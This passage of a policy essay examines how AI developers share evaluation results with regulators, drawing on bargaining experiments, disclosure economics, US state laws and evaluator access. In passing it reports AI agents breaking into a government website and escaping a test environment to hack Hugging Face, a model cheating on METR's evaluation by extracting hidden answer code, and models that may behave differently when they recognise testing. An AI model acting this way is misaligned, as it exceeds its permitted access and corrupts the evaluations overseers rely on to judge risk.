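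*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews the early experiments, in which two players bargained over how to divide lottery tickets for their own prizes. The players nearly always split the tickets close to evenly when neither knew the other's prize, but the player with the smaller prize tended to get more than half when both knew. Standard bargaining theory had predicted no difference, since the prizes did not change which divisions of the tickets were possible.

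Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied who knew both prizes. They also varied whether this was common knowledge, meaning that each player knew what the other knew, knew that the other knew this, and so on. Stanford University's *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, gives the share of games that ended without agreement:

| Who knew both prizes | With common knowledge | Without common knowledge |
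|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Full information did not produce more agreement. Disagreements were slightly more frequent when both players knew the prizes than when neither did, and without common knowledge they were about three times as frequent. Roth and Schoumaker summarize the experiment as showing more disagreement without common knowledge, but the figures support this only when the $5 player knew both prizes. The terms of the agreements also depended mainly on what the $5 player knew.

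Players failed to agree most often when an informed $5 player faced a $20 player who was unsure what the other knew. A likely reason is that the $5 player asked for well over half the tickets and the $20 player saw no justification for it. Something similar could happen if officials learned from a leak how much a launch was worth to a developer and then asked for expensive safeguards. The developer, unaware of the leak, might think the officials were bluffing.

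Ignorance can also make agreement easier at the expense of the less informed side. Huang, Kessler and Niederle, in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, found that buyers who placed a high value on an item offered less to sellers who did not know this, and the sellers accepted. A regulator that knows less than the developer might likewise sign an agreement it would have rejected had it known more.

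Two other experiments from Roth's group suggest why information changes the terms. In the first, the prizes came in chips, and players could see how many chips the other stood to win but not what they were worth. Seeing the chip counts made no significant difference, and players still tended to split the tickets evenly. Knowing the other's prize in money had shifted the terms, although players could have made the same arguments with either kind of information. A benchmark score may be like a chip count. An official who learns that a model scored 62 on a biology test has little reason to change a demand without knowing what someone could do with such a model.

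In the second experiment, Roth and Schoumaker told all players both prizes, $40 and $10, but trained them to expect different splits. For the first 15 of 25 games, some players unknowingly faced a computer that taught them to expect an 80–20 split in favour of the $10 player, while others learned to expect an even one. They then played people with the same training and could see one another's recent results. Groups with different expectations reached different terms. Past deals therefore affect new ones even when everyone knows the payoffs, and the first few release agreements may set what later developers and regulators think they can get.

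### Regulators and companies at one table

The closest large-scale precedent in government is negotiated rulemaking, which the US Congress wrote into law in 1990. An agency brings together companies, campaign groups and others that a planned rule would affect, and they try to agree on its text before the agency formally proposes it. Supporters expected that if these groups shared information and settled their differences early, rulemaking would take less time and lead to fewer lawsuits.

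In *Assessing Consensus*, Cary Coglianese (1997) tested the claims that negotiating regulations saves time and reduces lawsuits, mainly using rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. Negotiation saved no appreciable time, and opponents challenged negotiated rules in court at least as often as ordinary ones.

Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to develop the method, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He disputed how Coglianese had measured the time and decided which rules counted as negotiated. He also argued that the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how serious they were. This last point has some merit, because a suit over one technical clause is a much smaller failure than a suit to strike down the whole rule.

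Even if Coglianese's figures are right, they don't isolate the effect of shared evidence. Agencies choose which rules to negotiate and may pick unusually easy or unusually contentious ones. The procedure also brings in more parties and asks them to agree on exact wording, which gives them more to argue about. Still, the record is evidence against assuming that putting regulators and companies in one room with the same documents will by itself prevent later disputes.

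### Bargaining between language models

Language models can play the same bargaining game many times with only the information changed. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, each playing against a copy of itself. In one game, a buyer and a seller exchanged a few messages about the price of a single item. There was always a price that suited both. In the "coarse" condition, the models received only that fact. In the "full" condition, each also received the other's exact limit.

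Some models agreed more often with full information. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with four messages allowed, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 70% to 93.3%. For xAI's Grok 4.7, with six messages, it rose from 80% to 100%. Each percentage is based on 30 negotiations, so GPT-5.1 reached seven more deals and Grok 4.7 reached six more.

The deals were much less even. Erdogan and colleagues scored each one from 0 to 1, where an equal split of the gain scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. The average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24 for GPT-5.1's deals and from 0.89 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7's. When a Grok seller opened the talks with full information, it took 98.7% of the gain on average. Other models used the information differently, and with six messages, seven of the ten models did better on a measure that counted both agreement and how evenly the gain was split.

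In a second game, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single sealed price. Full information led every model's sellers to ask for prices further above their costs and nearly every model's buyers to offer further below what the item was worth to them, so profitable trades fell through. The total gain fell for nine of the ten models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%. Chatterjee and Samuelson's buyers and sellers also missed good deals by pricing this way, but they did it because they could not see each other's limits.

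In a third game, the models traded goods. With ten kinds of goods, full information raised total gains for nine of the ten models, because there were many possible exchanges and knowing the exact values helped the models find the good ones. Talks over a frontier model's release also involve several terms at once, and knowing what each term is worth to the other side could help negotiators find a better package.

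This is weak evidence about regulators. The researchers told the models to maximise their own gain, whereas officials have legal duties and answer to the public. The games had no later rounds in which a reputation could matter, and the results varied so much between models that it is hard to say which, if any, resembles a human negotiator. Most importantly, the models received exact and true figures for each side's limit, but an evaluation result is evidence about a risk, and people can disagree about what it means.

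### Who interprets the result

Both sides in the mock lawsuits had the full file, and much of their difficulty in agreeing came from reading it as plaintiff or defendant. For a developer and a regulator, who interprets an evaluation result may therefore matter as much as who receives it.

Someone without a stake could interpret the result before the two sides take positions on it. Erdogan and colleagues tested a loosely related idea in their trading game, where a third copy of the model proposed a deal that both traders had to accept. For the four models they tested, the mediator came close to the maximum total gain when it had both traders' exact values. When the traders dealt with each other directly, they did better with only a ranking of the other's preferences. However, the mediator had instructions to maximise the total gain, and an evaluator that depends on a developer for access or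 on a government for its budget may be less neutral.

A developer and a regulator could each list the weaknesses in their own case without a third party. The developer could write down why its tests might understate the danger, such as too little time or testers with too little skill. The regulator could write down why the tests might overstate it, such as a test network with weaker defences than a real one. The students did this privately, before any bargaining, and a company's lawyers might resist writing such a list if the regulator could later demand to see it. The students were also predicting a judge's ruling, so there was a correct figure for their forecasts to approach. A developer and a regulator arguing over an unreleased model have no such figure, and may keep interpreting the same result differently until the model has been in use for some time.

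## Will a developer share results that count against it?

In the mock lawsuits, both sides started with the same file. A regulator usually has to wait for the developer to share its evaluation results, and a developer with a bad result has a reason to withhold it. But economists have a well-known argument for expecting bad results to come out even if no law requires disclosure.

### Why silence can give a developer away

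Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. They wrote about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the same reasoning applies in this invented example with AI developers. Every developer has tested its model and has a harm score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The regulator can check any score it sees, sharing a score costs nothing, and everyone knows that every developer has one. The regulator sets stricter conditions when it expects more harm, so each developer wants its model to look as harmless as possible.

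If no developer shares its score, the regulator assumes each one has the average score of 50. Developers with scores below 50 would get easier conditions by sharing, so they share. The remaining scores are between 50 and 100, so the regulator now assumes a score of 75 for any developer that doesn't share. Developers between 50 and 75 then share too, and the average of the remaining scores rises to 87.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of 100 has no reason to share. Economists call this process unravelling.

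*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) explains that disclosure is often incomplete in practice. Sellers choose what to reveal, delay bad news or hide it in complicated descriptions. For example, makers of good food products tend to disclose information on their labels, while makers of bad ones often don't. Compulsory food labels have changed what people buy.

Unravelling starts only if low-risk developers gain by sharing. In the earlier example of a regulator that makes a single demand, a low-risk developer lost 30 whether or not it shared its result. It had no reason to share, so the regulator could infer nothing from its silence. Unravelling is more likely where sharing a good result benefits the developer, for example by allowing an earlier launch or fewer safeguards.

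### When a developer may have nothing to share

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling also stops if some parties may have no information. A developer can prove what its result was, but it can hardly prove that it never ran a test. A developer with a bad result can therefore say nothing and appear to have no result.

Suppose half of the developers in the example have no result. Tested developers share scores below some cut-off *t* and hide those above it. Out of every 100 developers, 50 are untested, with an average harm of 50. Of the 50 tested ones, (100 − *t*)/2 stay silent, and their average harm is (100 + *t*)/2, halfway between the cut-off and 100. The regulator cannot tell the silent developers apart, so it expects the average harm of the whole silent group from each. A developer exactly at the cut-off gets the same treatment whether it shares or not, so *t* must equal that average:

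*t* = [50 × 50 + (100 − *t*)/2 × (100 + *t*)/2] ÷ [50 + (100 − *t*)/2]

Multiplying out gives *t*² − 400*t* + 20,000 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 100 is 200 − √20,000, or about 58.6, so 41% of tested developers hide their results. The average harm from those who hide results is about 79, but the regulator expects only 59. It also expects 59 from the untested developers, whose actual average is 50, so it sets stricter conditions for them than their average harm warrants.

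If *p* is the share of developers with no result, the same steps give a cut-off of 100/(1 + √*p*):

| Developers with no result | Highest harm score that a tested developer shares | Tested developers that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51 | 49% |
| 50% | 59 | 41% |
| 10% | 76 | 24% |
| 1% | 91 | 9% |
| 0% | 100 | 0% |

Even when only one developer in a hundred has no result, the most dangerous 9% of the tested models stay hidden.

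A regulator could solve this problem by requiring every developer to test. Requiring developers to share any results they have, while leaving testing optional, could make things worse. When sharing is optional and half of the developers are untested, a developer that tests in secret can share low scores and withhold high ones, so it gets conditions that fit an average harm of 41. A developer that skips the test gets conditions that fit a harm of 59. If developers had to share every result, the regulator would know that silent developers hadn't tested and would expect a harm of 50 from them. Tested developers would also average 50, so nobody would gain by paying for a test.

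In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn of the same problem in actual legislation. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly.

Developers of frontier models seldom lack results entirely. More often, nobody has tested the final version, or the evaluators ran out of time, as SecureBio did when it had four days to test Astra. A regulator would struggle to tell from outside whether a gap in the results arose by accident or because it suited the developer.

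Unravelling also depends on the regulator being able to check the results. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), companies do not make standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. Hacking results are easier to check because a government tester can rerun the test. But a developer's reassurance about loss of control proves little, so a regulator has less reason to be suspicious when the developer offers none.

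### What a developer could lose by sharing

Sharing may also burden developers. If the burden on each developer in the original example is equivalent to 10 points of harm, those with scores above 80 stay silent even though everyone knows they have a result.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) reports that AI companies worry about sharing results because poor security outside their own organisations could expose trade secrets or damage their reputation. Some results could also be illegal to hold. If a model can work out classified information about nuclear weapons, the person who prompted it might face criminal charges under American secrecy laws. The paper also notes that companies had no obvious office in the US government to report to. Testing agreements with CAISI have since given the companies that signed them a point of contact.

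Developers may also avoid sharing bad results, or even writing them down, because written findings could be used against them in a lawsuit. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could increase the developer's liability if someone is harmed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that where no law requires documentation, developers have an incentive to suppress records of danger.

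*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that a developer with sound practices could reduce its exposure to lawsuits by publishing independently verified information. Developers with poor practices would then be the most exposed, so only the safer companies have this incentive to publish. The report also describes how litigation eventually revealed evidence that the tobacco industry had hidden and led to a settlement with 52 attorneys general in 1998. The concealment proved expensive for the companies, but only after enormous damage to public health.

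Developers may also fear that reporting bad news will lead to stricter rules. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website with health statistics. OpenAI told the government in September, through a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). By November the government had announced a new regulator and compulsory duties. The episode might persuade other developers to say nothing, though it cannot show how the government would have treated a prompt report, because the government objected to the late disclosure as well as to the break-in.

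Smaller problems are even easier to keep quiet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insurance for AI agents, argues that no voluntary scheme is likely to make developers share near misses that could hurt their reputation. Arnold and Llerena also see a fairness problem, because while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

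### What a developer could gain

Developers share some unfavourable results, and one motive may be to avoid regulation. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily gave models to the American and British testing bodies. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw this as part of an attempt to avoid strict rules. That is a journalist's reading of the companies' motives, but if it is correct, they will share less once they stop expecting such rules.

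Promises can also build trust if companies keep them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to be open about how they manage risk. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes the exceptions to this promise. A company may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but it should still share the details with trusted bodies such as its home government.

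Some companies made more specific promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic promised to tell the US government if a model needed protections above a certain level. Google DeepMind wrote only that it "aims to" share information with the authorities about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk. When the institute reviewed the leading companies again a year later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A regulator that offered lighter rules in exchange for voluntary disclosure would have to allow for the possibility that developers will weaken their commitments later.

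### How much developers disclose

The best count of what large developers disclose is the Transparency Index, for which Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 items. Twelve companies disclosed evaluations of their main model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated the model's risks before release and reported the results when they released it. Three reported how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation.

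The difference between twelve and four is roughly what one would expect if companies share results that help sales and regulators don't punish silence. But a company could fail the item on risk because it didn't test, reported late or hid a result, and the index doesn't show which. The same uncertainty protects silent developers in Dye's argument.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues had replaced many items and made others stricter, which may explain some of the drop. Companies were also less willing to take part. Fourteen submitted reports in 2024 and only seven did in 2025, although the team approached more companies in 2025. One that declined said its staff were too busy.

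Customers may put more pressure on developers than regulators do. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on the index, on average, as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risk, so it wants to see the evidence. The index covered five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, and all five finished in the middle of the table. They seem to want to avoid a bad ranking but seem to have little reason to earn a very good one.

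The index covers models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer counts of other groups are even lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, nine of which had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately, and the count includes many models that were not at the frontier when released.

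Researchers led by the University of Cambridge looked at 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or filling in forms. Four had their own system card, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, IBTimes Singapore reported in *Most AI Agents Skip Safety Reports*. Many developers rely on the safety report for the underlying model, but an agent's tools and memory can create dangers that tests of the model alone would miss.

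Developers can also publish only half of the results a regulator needs. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies reported tests both with and without safeguards. A regulator needs both sets of results to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one with good filters. The difference matters because attackers may get round the filters or steal the model. Of the companies reviewed, only OpenAI gave detailed comparisons, in its system card for o1. Anthropic had tested a version that seldom refused requests but did not report how the protected version performed. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave results with safeguards but not without them. Meta's public account of its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks was one sentence, which did not make clear whether the safeguards were on.

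Those models are now old, and the companies' practices may have changed. The review still shows that a developer can publish a true result and leave out another that would change its meaning. Bowen and colleagues recommend requiring developers to disclose both results to approved government bodies, even where security prevents full publication.

A developer can also influence what there is to disclose. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe how companies handle evidence that counts against them. A company may steer which research gets done, restrict who sees the findings, cast doubt on evidence it dislikes, or avoid acknowledging a risk at all. The paper classifies these practices but does not measure how often AI companies use them. The unravelling argument deals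 only with whether a company reveals a finding it already has. If a company steers research away from a danger, its silence can look innocent because the finding was never made.

### Do firms that report themselves get better terms elsewhere?

A regulator can make sharing more attractive by penalizing developers less for problems they report themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done this since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and promptly corrects it can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. If the company found the violation in some other way, that part is reduced by 75%. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations found through monitoring that the law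 already required.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short compared facilities that had reported their own violations with facilities that had not. Regulators later focused less of their enforcement effort on the self-reporting facilities. Those facilities also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified on average.

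It is harder to say whether the policy caused the improvement, because companies choose whether to report, and those that do may already have been planning to clean up. They also choose what to report. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that self-reported violations were typically minor and concerned paperwork more often than those the agency found itself. An AI developer might similarly disclose that a filter is weak but not that a model can help make a weapon. In an earlier study, Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to report themselves when regulators were already watching them closely, which suggests that leniency works best alongside inspections.

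Aviation is the other common model, and Kolt and colleagues mention its reporting practices as an example for AI. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes names before sharing its findings, so the aviation regulator does not see who reported. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, unless it involved an accident or a crime, or the pilot had another violation in the previous five years. The reports help identify hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are, because nobody knows how many people don't report.

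Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have written a report about a confusing runway sign, but only a few companies could have written one about a new model that escaped its test environment. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports, which could work for common faults but probably not for the surprising results that a regulator most wants to see.

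The leniency schemes also mostly cover past mistakes that the company can correct. A developer with a bad evaluation result has often broken no rule, so there is no fine to reduce. It wants permission to release the model, or at least no delay. A regulator that promised this in exchange for any bad result would give up its main reason for asking for results. The regulator could more safely promise not to punish the developer for what the result reveals, while still requiring safeguards. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported such protections, known as safe harbours, for risks that a developer reports before it has a remedy.

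### What American states require

Three states no longer rely only on developers' goodwill. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December, and Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. The laws are similar. Illinois places its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

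Under California's law, large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

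Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Different readers get different parts of what a large developer reports there:

| What the developer provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk | The public |
| Full audit report | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
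| Summary of the audit, with sensitive parts removed | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | State emergency agency |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at immediate risk | State emergency agency and Attorney General |

The audits begin in January 2028. National Law Review gives the same start date for the frameworks and incident reports, but EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* gives January 2027 as the date the law takes effect and mentions January 2028 only for the audits.

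These laws make silence look more suspicious, because a large developer can no longer easily claim that it never assessed catastrophic risk. Illinois also prohibits materially false statements about such risk. But the developer largely designs its own framework, and the audit checks only whether it followed it. A developer could therefore choose easy tests, comply fully, and have little bad news to report.

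A penalty for concealment must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from hiding a result. In the invented example, if every tested developer shared its result, the regulator would expect a harm of 50 from the silent ones. A developer with a score of 100 could therefore save 50 by hiding it. If auditors uncovered half of all hidden results and the regulator then applied the conditions for the true score, it would also need to impose a fine worth at least 50 to remove the advantage of hiding. If they uncovered only a quarter, the fine would have to be worth at least 150. Illinois caps the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue, and probably much less than a delayed launch would cost. Damage to its reputation might deter a company more than the fine.

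OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill probably appealed to them partly because a common rule makes rivals disclose too, so a candid company no longer stands out. Lawmakers also specified that the law gives private citizens no new right to sue, which removes one reason to withhold results. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the audits would require private auditors to make subjective judgements without national standards.

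The duty to report incidents is narrow. Arnold and Llerena explain that the three states define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws required OpenAI to report this incident. When the laws do require a report, it need contain little more than the date and a short summary.

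The results may also not reach the people who negotiate over a release. A state emergency agency has no part in CAISI's talks with developers, and some of the state laws restrict what officials may share from assessments of models used inside a company. A federal official could be negotiating safeguards for a model without seeing a relevant risk summary held in an Illinois office.

### Australia's proposal

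Australia plans to give a regulator more direct access to evidence. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that frontier AI companies operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. These duties are not yet law, and the law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement included no draft bill, start date or thresholds for which models it would cover.

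If the institute can test a model itself, it depends less on the developer's willingness to share. It would still need the developer's help to test well, because the developer knows where earlier tests found problems. A parliamentary committee has recommended embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to the company. Such access would make it harder for a developer to claim it had no results, because the evaluators could see which tests its staff had run.

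The Australian plans include both a new punishment for companies and protections for reporting problems. A government review proposed a criminal offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, and the government accepted all of the review's recommendations. The offence would give companies a strong reason to be careful both with their models and about what they admit. The same review recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee went further. Under its proposal, regulators could not penalise a company based on information it was required to hand over about possible unauthorised activity, but they could investigate independently and penalise what they found.

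## How far can a regulator rely on the results it is given?

Testing agreements and the new state laws will give officials more results, but officials can still draw the wrong conclusions from them. In the unravelling argument, a developer could hide its harm score but not falsify it, because the regulator could check any score it saw. A regulator that cannot check scores learns much less. Even an accurate result may reveal little about how dangerous the model is if the developer chose an easy test, the testers made only a few attempts, or the model cheated.

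### Claims nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker with different interests when nobody can verify what the speaker says. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

Suppose a developer's harm score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the regulator matches the strictness of its conditions to the harm it expects. The developer wants conditions 10 points milder than its score warrants. If the regulator believed any score it was given, a developer with a score of 60 would claim 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, the developer would then claim 40, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from exact numbers.

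A less precise statement can still be credible. In the most informative equilibrium of this example, the developer reveals only whether its score is below or above 70, and the regulator responds with a strictness of 35 or 85, the average harm in each group. A developer with a score of exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between them. Developers with lower scores want a strictness closer to 35, and those with higher scores want one closer to 85, so none of them gains by lying. However, the regulator treats a model with a score of 5 the same as one with a score of 65.

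The developer can convey more when its interests are closer to the regulator's. If it wanted conditions only 2 points milder than the regulator did, it could credibly distinguish five ranges, the narrowest from 96 to 100 and the widest from 0 to 36. If it wanted them 25 or more points milder, the regulator would learn nothing.

Outsiders cannot yet verify developers' reassurances about loss of control, so these reassurances are close to cheap talk, the game theory term for claims that carry no penalty even if false. A developer that lies may break the Illinois law or lose its reputation, but these penalties deter it only if it thinks someone could find out.

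### A true result from a convenient test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a speaker who chooses a test and must report its result truthfully. Suppose 30% of models are safe, and the regulator approves a model if it is at least 50% confident that the model is safe. The regulator would approve no models without a test, and the safe 30% with a perfect one.

The developer can get more models approved with a weaker test that passes every safe model and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Out of every 100 models, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones pass. A model that passes is then 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for the regulator to approve it. The developer has doubled its chance of approval, from 30% to 60%, without falsifying anything.

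The regulator in this example knows how the test works, so nobody has deceived it. But it gains nothing, because half of its approvals are mistakes, and at 50% confidence it considers approval no better than refusal. A regulator that wrongly believed the test caught every unsafe model would do worse, since it would approve the same models and feel certain they were safe. A developer could easily create such a test, accidentally or deliberately, by allowing too few days for testing, leaving out the hardest tasks, or choosing testers who don't know how to get the best performance from a model.

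A regulator could respond by requiring more confidence that a model is safe. If it approved models only at 75% confidence, the developer's best test would pass one unsafe model in seven, and approvals would fall to 40%. At 90%, the test could pass only one unsafe model in 21, and approvals would fall to about 33%. The regulator would have to keep its word, though, and refuse models that it would otherwise have accepted.

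A regulator could also take the choice of test away from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the ones a company has selected.

### What a few runs can show

Suppose testers ask a model for help with a weapon in 100 independent runs, and its safeguards hold every time. The true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a model that fails that often would get through 100 runs without a failure almost 5% of the time. At 10,000 such requests a day, that would mean 300 failures. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. A hundred slightly reworded versions of one question would provide much weaker evidence than independent runs. Attackers also don't pick their requests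 at random, so they may succeed more often than the testers did.

Hacking tests often involve far fewer attempts. UK AISI measured how often Anthropic's models could complete a simulated attack on a network. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint, or saved version, succeeded in 6 of 10. The 95% intervals, or ranges of true success rates that fit each result reasonably well, are roughly 7–65% and 26–88%.

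The apparent doubling of the success rate, from three in ten attempts to six in ten, could easily be due to chance. If the two versions were equally capable, nine successes in twenty attempts would still be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. A rule that required extra safeguards above a 50% success rate would require them only for the second version, although the uncertainty intervals for both versions include 50%.

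The results are much stronger evidence that the model can carry out the attack than that it improved between versions, since a single success shows that the attack is possible. An attacker can usually try again. Even at a success rate of 7%, ten independent attempts would give about a 52% chance of at least one success, and at 30% the chance would be 97%. A regulator could reasonably demand safeguards based on the first three successes, while treating any claim about improvement between versions with caution.

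### When the score depends on the scoring

Running a test more times reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

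Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. As METR (2026) reported, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators counted such attempts:

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
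| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measure of Sol's abilities. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and METR had few long tasks to begin with. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

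How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how much honest programming work Sol can do should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about a model that ignores its instructions might count a successful exploit as evidence of ability. If a developer and a regulator don't agree on the scoring before the test, each could quote the figure that suits it, much as the players in the mock lawsuits interpreted the same file differently.

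METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so an outside evaluator's conclusion can depend on the developer's own evidence.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review covered only confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

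Results about behaviour are harder still to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, and found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might be more worried, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who only tests the finished model from outside cannot tell whether a good result comes from a well-behaved model or from one that recognises when it is being watched.

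### Deeper access and what it costs

Outside evaluators would miss fewer problems if they could examine a model more closely and for longer. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note. They propose three access levels:

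- **AL1:** Evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, but they receive minimal information about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2:** Evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information about it. This suits a release with a significant jump in ability.
- **AL3:** Evaluators have full access to the model's internals, can retrain it for tests, and receive comprehensive information. This suits a much more capable model, or a release decision that depends on the results.

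Deeper access can reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers. If a test gives a surprising result, evaluators with more time can repeat it and find out whether a fault in their own set-up was the cause. A developer with a safe model can therefore also benefit from granting that access.

Giving outside evaluators access also carries risks for the developer. An evaluator who learns how to get round a model's filters could leak the method, and one who works with several companies might carry trade secrets between them. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers must also assign staff to supervise the work, and a longer evaluation may delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems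 with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms.

Brundage and colleagues classify audits by how much confidence they justify, which depends on access, time and method together. They call their four categories AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and estimated in January 2026 when each would become feasible:

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Feasible |
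|---|---|---|---|---|
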